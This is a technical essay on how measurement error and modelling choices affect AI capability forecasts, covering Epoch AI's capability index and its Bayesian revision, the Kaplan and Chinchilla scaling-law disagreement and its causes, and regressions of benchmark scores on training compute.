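A single benchmark covers only a limited range of ability, so Epoch AI's index, the ECI, joins many of them together. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

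score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

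Dividing a logit error by the slope converts it to ECI points. On a 200-question benchmark with a slope of 0.21, the sampling error is 0.7 ECI points at a score of 50% and 2.0 points at 97%. With a slope of 0.08, the errors are 1.8 and 5.2 points.

The analyst estimates all the capabilities (C), difficulties (D) and slopes (α) together. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. The data determine only relative positions, because adding a constant to every C and D, or doubling every C and D and halving every α, leaves every predicted score unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

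A single score per model doesn't show which kinds of task the model is better at. Ho and colleagues found that the formula predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which requires interpreting images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone but 164 on software engineering. If a developer starts to emphasise mathematics, its models' general scores could therefore change, depending on how many mathematics benchmarks the index contains.

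Many models can be run in several settings, such as different reasoning modes. According to the website Aigazine, the index now takes each model's best result across settings. That is reasonable for measuring what a model can do at its best, but the best of several noisy results is too high on average. If five settings are equally good and each score has an independent error of 3.5 points, the highest score exceeds the true value by 4.1 points on average. Near a score of 50%, that adds 0.8 ECI points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and 2.1 points on one with a slope of 0.08.

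The real excess is smaller because every setting is tested on the same questions, so the errors are partly correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the excess is 2.9 percentage points. But if recent models were tested in five settings and older ones in one, the excess raises only the recent scores and makes the trend too steep.

### The Bayesian version

In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced the statistical method behind the index with a Bayesian one. The original method, from Ho and colleagues, was least squares with a penalty on large parameter values, and its error bars showed how far a model's estimated capability could move before the fit became 5% worse. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, say the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

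The new version keeps the same S-curve. Epoch AI gives capability and difficulty flat priors, which treat all values in a broad range as equally likely, and assumes nothing about how capability depends on compute, release date or developer. The slopes of different benchmarks come from a common distribution, whose spread Epoch AI estimates from the data. A benchmark with few results therefore gets a slope closer to the typical one. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

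Scores scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's own noise level. Sampling error has the same form. If the choice of questions were the only source of noise, a 200-question benchmark would have a σ_b of 0.035. Epoch AI's prior for the typical σ_b centres on 0.1, which is the sampling error of a 25-question benchmark. The prior is larger because it also covers everything else that moves a score away from the curve, including specialisation and differences in testing.

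The formula has no term for errors that several scores share. If a developer optimises for coding tests, its models will score higher on all of them than the curve predicts, but the calculation treats each high score as separate evidence of general capability. This makes the intervals too narrow.

Before the change, the 90% intervals for leading models were typically three to five points wide. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o1-mini a range of 133.0 to 138.0 and o1 a range of 140.9 to 143.7. In the Bayesian version, the two anchor models have no uncertainty because they define the scale, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. A model at 174 is 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than twice the distance between the anchors. If the fit understated the underlying gap between the anchors by 5% but was otherwise correct, that model's score should have been about 172.

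An error like this shifts the estimates for all the newest models together, so comparing their separate intervals overstates the uncertainty about which model is better. Suppose two models score three points apart, and the error in each score has a standard deviation of two points. The chance that the higher-scoring model is better is 86% if the errors are independent, but 99% if their correlation is 0.8. A Bayesian fit produces thousands of joint draws of all the models' capabilities, so an analyst can estimate this chance by counting how often one model is better than the other.

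Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data, because it fits all the models together. Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Mantell and Stewart's figures for 23 October were 169 and 166. The three-point difference for GPT-6 Astra equals more than two months of progress at the recent rate, so a forecaster should take every score from the same release of the index. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 exceeded the earlier trend for reasoning models. A forecaster who compares that score with a line fitted to pre-November values can't tell how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the new method.

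### Where to put a perfect score

The Bayesian version of the ECI models scores with a beta distribution, which can't produce exactly 0% or 100%. Epoch AI therefore clips the data, recording a perfect score as 99.9% and a zero as 0.1%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) found that the choice of clipping values affects the results.

This is because, under the beta distribution, a score affects the capability estimate through its logit, which is 4.6 for 99%, 6.9 for 99.9% and 9.2 for 99.99%. The logit of 100% is infinite, so the cut-off determines how much a perfect score raises the estimate. The table gives the capability that best fits a single perfect score on a benchmark with a difficulty of 145.4 and a noise level of 0.1.

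| Perfect score recorded as | Best-fitting expected score | ECI with a slope of 0.21 | ECI with a slope of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.4% | 163 | 191 |
| 99.9% | 98.8% | 167 | 201 |
| 99.99% | 99.3% | 169 | 207 |

The index changes much less, because each model's other scores also constrain its capability estimate. But the strongest models have the largest number of perfect scores, and they are at the end of the trend, where an error changes the slope most.

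If the number of questions is known, an analyst could avoid clipping by modelling the number of correct answers. A model with a true success rate of 99% will sometimes get 200 out of 200, so that score needs no adjustment. The analyst would still need a term for noise that doesn't come from sampling.

### Does the scale have equal units?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The researcher Gregory Lewis objects that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends on the curve the analyst assumes.

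On the logistic curve, the steps from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% are each one unit. On the probit curve, which would usually fit about as well, the last step is a fifth smaller than the first.

Lewis considers the choice between such curves a minor problem, because the broad trend would look much the same. The more serious problem is that the index assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and slope. There is no obvious reason why this should be true of coding tasks, science questions and chess puzzles. If the shapes can differ freely, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

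Lewis also argues that a shared artefact can move several indices at once. The ECI frontier rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and METR's time horizons also began to rise faster in 2024. At the same time, test makers were releasing many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. METR's tasks similarly change from short, single-step ones to longer ones near the point where its trend steepens. Both measures could therefore have started to favour reasoning models at about the same time, so the two trends may not independently confirm each other.

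When Epoch AI compared the ECI with other measures, a set of mathematics benchmarks showed the same acceleration, while WeirdML did not. This fits Lewis's explanation, since WeirdML is a single test with a shallow slope, but it would also fit a real acceleration that was stronger in some skills than in others.

One reader asked Lewis what statistical test could decide the question, and suggested refitting the index with other curves or scoring each model only on benchmarks released before it. Lewis expects the acceleration to appear in both tests, though slightly weaker in the second, and wouldn't count that as confirmation, but would take its disappearance as strong evidence against the trend. This position is weak because it leaves few results that could count in the index's favour.

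Measurement theory offers a more constructive reply. The Rasch model is a simpler version of item response theory that gives every test item the same slope, so equal steps in ability multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* explains that researchers can test the conditions for such a scale in AI evaluation because they can observe the probability of a right answer by running a model on the same question many times. This doesn't work with people, who remember their answers. The test's limits include sampling error and the possibility that models differ along more than one dimension. Even if a scale passed, its units would be equal only for the ability to answer benchmark questions, and Lewis doubts that this is what most people mean by capability.

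A model's loss after pre-training doesn't depend on the choices of benchmark designers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but points out that RL doesn't affect it. It therefore misses the gains from RL that produced the reasoning models.

Unequal units in an index do little harm within the range of past data, because the analyst can use the same curve to convert an index value back into a benchmark score. They matter when the analyst extends the trend, because a trend that is straight in one set of units is curved in another, and the analyst can't tell from past data in which units it will stay straight.

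### Scores and indices as predictors

When a score is used to predict another benchmark, its noise shrinks the fitted slope toward zero. This attenuation gets worse as scores approach the ceiling. Suppose a group of models has a true spread of 0.5 logits on a 200-question benchmark. If they score around 50%, the reliability ratio λ is 0.93. If they score around 97%, λ is about 0.59, and the fitted slope is about two-fifths too small. A forecaster should therefore stop using a benchmark as a predictor once leading models have nearly solved it, even if it has the longest record.

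Noise affects an index less than a single benchmark because an index averages over many tests. Four reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and April 2025 (o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) had ECI scores from 137 to 147. The widths of their intervals imply a typical error of about 1.2 points. If the errors are classical, λ is about 0.9 for this small sample.

The new Bayesian method doesn't remove this attenuation. A Bayesian estimate can correct for it if the prior pulls noisy scores towards the average of similar models. Epoch AI's flat prior pulls them very little, so an analyst still has to correct the slope.

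Another problem arises when the index includes the benchmark the analyst wants to predict. Suppose an index averages ten benchmarks, and on each one, half of the variation between models is true capability and half is independent noise. The index explains 55% of the variation in the target benchmark if the target is one of the ten, but only 45% if the analyst leaves it out and averages the other nine. The lower figure applies to a future model that nobody has tested on the target. Leaving the target out also lowers the regression slope from 1.0 to 0.9, because the target's noise is no longer on both sides of the regression, where it hid the attenuation.

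After removing the target benchmark, the analyst can split the remaining benchmarks in half, build an index from each half and use the second index as another measurement of the capability the first one measures. This corrects the slope if the errors in the two indices are unrelated. Contamination or optimisation that affects both halves would leave some of the bias.

Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new and very hard benchmarks, because few models have done well on them and nearly all the data come from the flat bottom of the curve. An overestimate of five ECI points makes the forecast date for a score of 50% about four months too late at the recent rate of progress.

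Stable rankings don't guarantee that an index is a stable predictor. *The Price of Intelligence* adjusted the price of AI services for quality, using a capability score estimated from 4,605 benchmark results, and found that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but moved the price trend by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of 1.6. The trend moved because the removal changed the distances between models' scores, which a regression uses.

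The index also predicts some outcomes much better than others. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

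## Scaling laws fitted in controlled experiments

Developers who train their own series of models can measure model size and compute with little random error, but they still have to decide which parameters and operations to count. A rule that undercounts these by a larger share in small models than in large ones changes the fitted slope. In 2020, such a rule contributed to a mistake that led companies to train their largest models on too little text for about two years.

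### The Chinchilla formula

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted their final losses with the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᶜ,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The other five quantities come from the fit:

- *E* is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty.
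- *A*/*N*ᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size.
- *B*/*D*ᶜ is the extra loss from limited training.

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, a later refit of the formula gives a loss of 1.97. Of this, 1.82 is irreducible, and the model's limited size and limited training data each add about 0.08.

Because training compute is about 6*ND*, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens if the budget is fixed. Minimising *L* under that constraint gives a best model size that grows as compute to the power *c*/(*a* + *c*). This size exponent is the slope of the line when best model size is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes. If it is 0.5, the best model size and the number of training tokens grow by the same factor as compute increases.

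### Kaplan against Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, recommended training very large models on relatively little data. They estimated that the best model size scales as compute to the power 0.73, so ten times the compute calls for a model about 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the same exponent with three methods and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which means that model size and data should each grow about threefold for a tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows a thousandfold, model size grows by a factor of about 155 under the first rule and about 32 under the second.

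By 2022 most of the largest models had trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. DeepMind tested its scaling rule by training Chinchilla with as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the two studies disagreed because of the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every training length. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler explanation in how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan's team had left out the embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The embedding grows in proportion to a model's width, while the rest of the model grows roughly with the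 cube of its width. If *N* is the count without the embedding, the total is therefore about

*N* + 47,491 × *N*^(1/3).

A model with 1 million counted parameters has 5.7 million in total, so the count is too low by 0.76 orders of magnitude. At 1 billion counted parameters, the count is too low by only 0.02 orders of magnitude. A thousandfold increase in counted parameters is therefore only a 182-fold increase in total parameters.

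Leaving out embedding parameters made the slope too steep, whereas random error in compute would have made it too flat. The undercount affected both axes because Kaplan and colleagues calculated compute from the same parameter counts, and it shrank steadily as a share of the total as models grew. It also changed which model appeared best at each compute budget, since small models seemed to use less compute than they did. When Pearce and Song simulated Chinchilla's scaling law with Kaplan's counting rule and range of model sizes, they got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding parameters.

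Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) investigated the problem with over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced Kaplan's set-up on two text datasets, then corrected one thing at a time.

| Set-up | Size exponent, OpenWebText2 | Size exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also counting the output layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
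| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning rate schedule to the training length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the settings for each model size, without a decaying learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a prediction, is as large as the embedding. Leaving it out understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Including it closed 40% to 50% of the gap, while the schedule that DeepMind had suspected made little difference.

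The starting exponent of 0.86 is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's team first obtained 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 to adjust for batch size, the amount of text processed in each training step. Pearce and Song explain the 0.73 figure, so they attribute a larger share of the discrepancy to miscounting.

The other corrections deal with errors in the outcome, the loss. Kaplan's warm-up, the period when the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted longer than the whole ideal training run of some small models, so their losses were higher than necessary. Errors in the outcome also bias a slope if they depend on the predictor.

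None of this could be seen from how closely the line fit the data. The line with an exponent of 0.86 had an *R*² of 0.998, so the reverse-regression bounds described earlier would have run from 0.864 to 0.866. Those bounds are valid only if errors are unrelated to the true values, but here the errors depended on model size.

The counting rule matters less for predicting loss than for finding the best model size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters using six counting rules, and all six gave reasonable predictions of loss for larger models.

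### Data recovered from a figure

DeepMind's three methods for estimating how much data Chinchilla should train on gave inconsistent results. The third, which fits the formula directly, implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, while the other two supported the 20 that DeepMind used.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) repeated the fit with data they recovered from a chart in DeepMind's paper. Each point's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. The colour scale had only 256 shades, so each loss was precise only to about 0.01. They recovered 245 points and dropped five outliers, all from models trained on very little data for their size.

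| Quantity | DeepMind's fit | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| *A* | 406 | 482 (125) |
| *a* | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| *B* | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| *c* | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Size exponent | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) |

The difference comes mainly from a fault in DeepMind's fitting procedure, not from errors in reading the chart. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because they had averaged the fitting errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The same fault made their interval for the size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained an interval about 50 times wider and calculated that DeepMind would have needed some 600,000 training runs to justify its own.

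Rounding added further error. DeepMind's paper gave the data exponent *c* as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which raises the data term by 13% at 100 billion training tokens.

The refit agrees with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, but the best ratio is uncertain for large models. At 10²⁶ FLOP, ratios from 4 to 40 are consistent with the data, so the best model could have from 0.65 trillion to 2 trillion parameters.

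DeepMind's second method is also biased. It trains models of several sizes at each compute budget, fits a parabola to their losses, and takes the model size at the lowest point as the best for that budget. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) traces systematic errors to asymmetrical loss curves and to model sizes that aren't centred on the optimum. An error that shifts the estimated best size by the same factor at every budget leaves the size exponent unchanged, but one that varies with compute changes it.

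### Changing the model sizes on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues began with the mismatch mentioned earlier. The parameter counts that DeepMind listed for 50 models are larger than those a standard formula gives, with a mismatch of up to 15.2%. The formula matches 44 of the 50 listed counts if it includes five attention matrices per layer instead of four.

None of the five fitted quantities differed significantly between these three sets of counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio fell by 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute with the listed counts and by 0.6 with the standard formula, but the uncertainty was too large to tell these trends apart.

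They then distorted the standard counts in four ways and refitted the formula each time.

| Change to the parameter counts | Range tested | What moved | What stayed about the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all by a constant | 0.001 to 1,000 | *A*, and the level of the tokens-per-parameter ratio | *a*, and the ratio's flat trend |
| Add a constant to all | −40 million to +40 million | *a* (0.20 to 0.48), *A*, *E* (1.57 to 1.90), and the ratio's trend | *B* and *c* |
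| Stretch or compress the range of sizes on a log scale by a factor *s* | 0.32 to 3.2 | *a* (0.35/*s*), *A*, and the ratio's trend | *E*, *B* and *c* |
| Add random noise | 1% to more than a factor of 20 | Wider intervals, lower *a* and *A*, and a higher ratio | The ratio's trend |

Multiplying every parameter count by the same number only shifts the points sideways. If an analyst counted every model as twice its real size, the recommended ratio would fall from 20 to about 10 tokens per counted parameter. The recommendation would still work as long as the developer following it counted parameters the same way.

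A constant added to every parameter count is more serious because it affects small models most. Adding 40 million parameters nearly doubles the smallest model, at 42 million, but enlarges the largest by only 0.3%. This shrinks the range of model sizes from 2.6 to 2.3 orders of magnitude, so the fitted curve is steeper. Subtracting 40 million leaves the smallest model with about 2 million, which stretches the range to 3.8 orders of magnitude and makes the curve shallower.

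Omitting the embedding is a real example of roughly this kind of error. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in Pearce and Song's work, including it raised the exponent *a* from 0.135 to 0.366. DeepMind's team counted the embedding, but omitting it would have caused less error in their experiments than in Kaplan's, because most of their models had over 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had under 100 million.

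Stretching the range of recorded sizes by a factor *s* divides the exponent *a* by almost exactly *s*, and even a mild stretch matters in a long extrapolation. With the replication's refitted constants, the best tokens-per-parameter ratio falls by about a fifth over four orders of magnitude of compute. If the range were stretched by 10% (*s* = 1.1), the analyst would predict a fall of about half.

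Random noise causes noticeable attenuation only when it is large. If the sizes were spread evenly on the log scale, the formula for a straight line would give a reliability ratio of 0.99 for noise of 15%, and 0.74 for noise that typically changes a size by a factor of 2.7.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that Chinchilla's main results withstand sizeable errors. That conclusion is fair for the advice on how to divide a compute budget, but less so for the loss itself. Adding constants to the parameter counts moved *E*, the estimated irreducible loss, by 0.33, about twice the 0.16 gap between Chinchilla's loss and the irreducible level. The study altered only the parameter counts, so it did not test the effect of possible errors in the losses and token counts.

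### How one wrong measurement affects the forecast

Lourie and colleagues derive how far a single error moves an extrapolated loss. They assume a straight line on logarithmic axes, with *u* for log scale and *y* for log loss, fitted to *K* models. The forecast at a scale *u*\* is the average of the losses plus the slope times the distance from the average scale *ū*:

1. The slope is the sum of (*u*ⱼ − *ū*)*y*ⱼ over all the models, divided by *S*, the sum of the squared distances (*u*ⱼ − *ū*)².
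2. The forecast is therefore a weighted sum of the measured losses, in which model *j* has the weight *h*ⱼ = 1/*K* + (*u*\* − *ū*)(*u*ⱼ − *ū*)/*S*.
3. If the log loss of model *j* is wrong by ε, the forecast is wrong by *h*ⱼε.

For five models at equally spaced scales, numbered 1 to 5, the average scale is 3 and *S* is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. In a forecast at scale 7, two steps beyond the largest model, the weight on model *j* is 0.2 + 0.4 × (*j* − 3).

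| Model | Weight for a prediction at scale 3 | Weight for a forecast at scale 7 | Weight for a forecast at scale 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 0.2 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 (largest) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

If the largest model's loss is 3% too high, the forecast at scale 7 is also 3% too high. The same error in the smallest model makes the fitted line steeper, so the forecast is 1.8% too low. In the middle model, it raises the whole line slightly without tilting it, so the forecast is 0.6% too high. The five models' weights always add up to 1, so an error shared by all of them carries over unchanged. If the models instead have independent errors of the same typical size, the forecast's typical error is 1.34 times that size, compared with 0.45 times for a prediction at scale 3.

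Errors in the predictor, multiplied by the slope, have nearly the same effect as errors in the measured loss. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.057, as Kaplan estimated, recording compute 15% too high has about the same effect as recording loss 0.8% too high.

The ends of the range therefore need the most care, but the smallest models are also the hardest to train well. Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations of training settings, such as learning rate and batch size. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They could not see a scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations per model size, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. If poor tuning raises the smallest model's loss by 5%, the weights above imply that the forecast loss at scale 7 will be about 3% too low, so large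 models will look better than they will be.

### The irreducible loss

Analysts need to know *E* to get the straight line, because only the part of the loss above *E* follows a power law. In practice they estimate it in the same fit as the other constants, and results from small models don't constrain it much because their losses are still far above it. The table compares the two sets of Chinchilla constants, with 20 training tokens per parameter in the first three rows.

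| Parameters | Loss with DeepMind's constants | Loss with the refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 1 trillion | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| No limit on size or data | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two curves match at a billion parameters but diverge at larger sizes. With DeepMind's Chinchilla constants, reaching a loss of 1.79 takes about 10²⁶ FLOP, but with the refitted constants, no amount of compute is enough. This difference affects any timeline model built on the Chinchilla constants.

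Leaving *E* out altogether is worse. Kaplan's team fitted a pure power law, which has no floor. This partly explains why their exponent of 0.057 is so far below Chinchilla's 0.155 to 0.178, which describes only the reducible part of the loss. Pearce and Song simulated Chinchilla's law at Kaplan's scale, without the embedding or the floor, and got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069. A pure power law can fit small models well and still fail at larger scales. If the loss started at 2.53 for the billion-parameter model and fell with Kaplan's exponent, it would reach 1.56 at Chinchilla's compute, below both estimates of the irreducible loss.

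Estimating *E* also makes the fit more sensitive to individual errors. Suppose the reducible loss falls by a third at each of the five scales, and the analyst fits *E*, the exponent and the multiplier together by least squares. If the largest model's loss is 0.010 too high, the estimate of *E* rises by about 0.026. The same error in the middle model's loss is no longer harmless and lowers the estimate by about 0.014. This is because the analyst now infers *E* from how much the curve bends, which depends on the middle points as well as the ends.

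Lourie and colleagues saw this instability when they fitted the law several times to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four small model sizes. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of *E* varied widely, and those estimates determined the long-range forecasts. The choice of *E* could even reverse a comparison between two model designs that differed in where they placed the layers that keep the model's internal values in a stable range. The design that did worse in the experiments was forecast to overtake the other eventually if each had its own *E*, but never if they shared one.

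Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits* that better fitting software can't remove this ambiguity. Their method divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and calculates the smallest error that any curve in each box could have. It discards boxes where that error is too far above the best found so far, and splits the rest into smaller ones. This lets them find the highest and lowest forecasts among all curves that fit nearly as well as the best one. In a synthetic example extrapolated to about 300 times the largest compute in the data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit differed 75-fold in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

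They also fitted four real datasets with the standard method and about as many starting points as DeepMind used. Curves that fitted at least as well as the standard result gave estimates of the compute needed for a target loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread came from poor optimisation, because the standard results were 2% to 180% worse than the best possible fit.

These ranges are sensitivity bounds with no stated probability, but a 1% tolerance is strict. For a least-squares fit to 40 points with normal errors, a 95% interval for a single quantity would include curves that fit up to about 10% worse than the best one.

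The ranges also cover only curves of the Chinchilla form. *Skaling* (2026) compares that form with one that links the effects of model size and data. On one restricted set of training runs, the alternative reduced the error of the longest extrapolations from 9.8 to 1.6, but with the full set it reduced the error only from 2.5 to 2.3.

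## Regressions of capability on compute across models

Epoch AI plotted published models' accuracy on GPQA Diamond against estimated training compute and found that accuracy rose about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. The bounds described earlier allow for errors in the compute figures, which flatten such a slope, but not for differences between developers' training methods, which can make it too steep.

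### Pooling models from different developers

Owen (2024) fitted S-curves of benchmark scores against log compute, using published models from several families. Developers often train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. This takes more compute than necessary to reach a given loss, so Owen replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could reach the same loss under the Chinchilla formula.

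The size of this adjustment depends on the choice of Chinchilla constants. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. For the same loss, 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP would have been enough under the refitted constants, or 2.9 × 10²³ under DeepMind's original ones. The adjustment makes models more comparable, but for Llama 3 8B it also adds an uncertainty of about a third of an order of magnitude.

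Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, assumed instead that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Their method has three parts:

1. They compress each model's scores on standard benchmarks into a few capability measures. Across 77 models from 21 families, the first measure alone captured nearly 80% of the variation.
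2. Within a family, capability *S* rises in a straight line with log compute, *S* = *p* log *C* + *q*, where *p* and *q* belong to that family. The *R*² of these lines was above 0.9.
3. Across all families, a single S-curve relates *S* to the score on a harder task.

The third part doesn't use compute, so Ruan and colleagues could predict GPT-4's results on agent tasks from models weaker than GPT-3.5 without knowing how much compute OpenAI had used. The noise in the predictor comes from benchmark scores instead of compute estimates. But a forecaster who starts from a planned amount of compute still needs the line relating compute to capability for that model family, which requires testing some of the family's models.

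### Compute or release date as the input

Pimpale and colleagues compared the two inputs on 38 models, each time fitting to earlier models and predicting later ones. They predicted benchmark scores directly, through Elo ratings, or through the first of Ruan and colleagues' capability measures. The table gives the typical error for frontier models in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
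|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the capability measure | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date did better than compute on both indirect routes. In a separate test on all 38 models, where the researchers knew each new model's compute and date, compute did better, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6 for date. Developers release small and large models in the same month, so date is a weak predictor for an arbitrary model. It is a better predictor for a frontier model, because a frontier model's date reflects both the largest training runs and the best methods of the time.

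Compute errors are not a good explanation for the poor result through Elo. Linear fits from compute to either intermediate measure had an *R*² of at least 0.91 on frontier models, so classical error could have flattened them by no more than 9%. The test also used very few frontier models. The researchers counted a model as frontier if no model with less compute scored higher, which favours models whose compute is underestimated, whereas release dates have no such errors.

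### One average slope, many different slopes

A pooled regression gives an average slope that may not apply to any particular benchmark or developer. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how much the slope varies, using more than 4,000 entries on a leaderboard of open models. Their predictor was the log of the parameter count, not training compute. They let the slope differ by benchmark, model architecture, contributor and type of model, then divided the squared average slope by the total variance of these differences.

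The ratio of the squared average slope to the variance of slopes across contexts was 1.12, so the standard deviation was 94% of the average slope (1/√1.12). If the slopes are normally distributed, about one context in seven has a negative slope, where larger models do worse. Differences between benchmarks accounted for 30% of the variance in slopes, differences between contributors for 17%, and differences between architectures for 13%.

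Hardy and colleagues also express the ratio as a "reliability" of 0.53 (1.12/2.12). This differs from the reliability ratio λ, and dividing a slope by it would be a mistake. Parameter counts of open models are nearly exact, so correcting errors in them wouldn't make the slopes agree. Forecasting general capability instead of one benchmark helps. The slope for a general factor shared by all six benchmarks had a reliability of 0.97, although the two figures come from different models and aren't strictly comparable.

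### Bounds on two published slopes

The reverse-regression bounds apply most directly to a regression with one predictor. A 2025 forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, regressed the log of METR's time horizons on the log of Epoch AI's compute estimates and found a slope of 0.694 with an *R*² of 0.73. If the compute errors are classical, the true slope lies between 0.694 and 0.95, so ten times the compute goes with a time horizon 4.9 to 8.9 times as long.

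That range greatly affects long extrapolations. The post estimates that a model would need about 10³⁵ FLOP to complete tasks that take a person 100 years. If the models in the sample average 10²⁵ FLOP, the steepest slope within the bounds lowers the estimate to about 10³²·³ FLOP.

A larger regression shows the effect of assuming a size for the errors. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used 809 models to relate scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to log compute, with constants for developers and for three release periods. The log-odds of a correct answer rose by 0.789 for each tenfold increase in compute, with an *R*² of 0.526. For the larger half of the major developers' models (61 models), the slope was 0.467 and the *R*² was 0.614.

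The analyst can divide these slopes by λ but not by *R*², because *R*² includes what the developer and period constants explain. In the full sample, the model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as the one at the 5th, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.95 OOM. The spread among the 61 large models isn't published, so the table uses two assumed values. The lower one, 0.5 OOM, matches Epoch AI's figures for twelve models from 2023 and 2024 with 10²⁴ FLOP or more.

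The table is illustrative and does not estimate the true slopes. Its last column assumes that the constants absorb 30% of the variance in compute, which raises the attenuation as described earlier. The constants probably absorb a good deal of this variance, because Mertens and colleagues grouped the smaller developers by how much compute they use.

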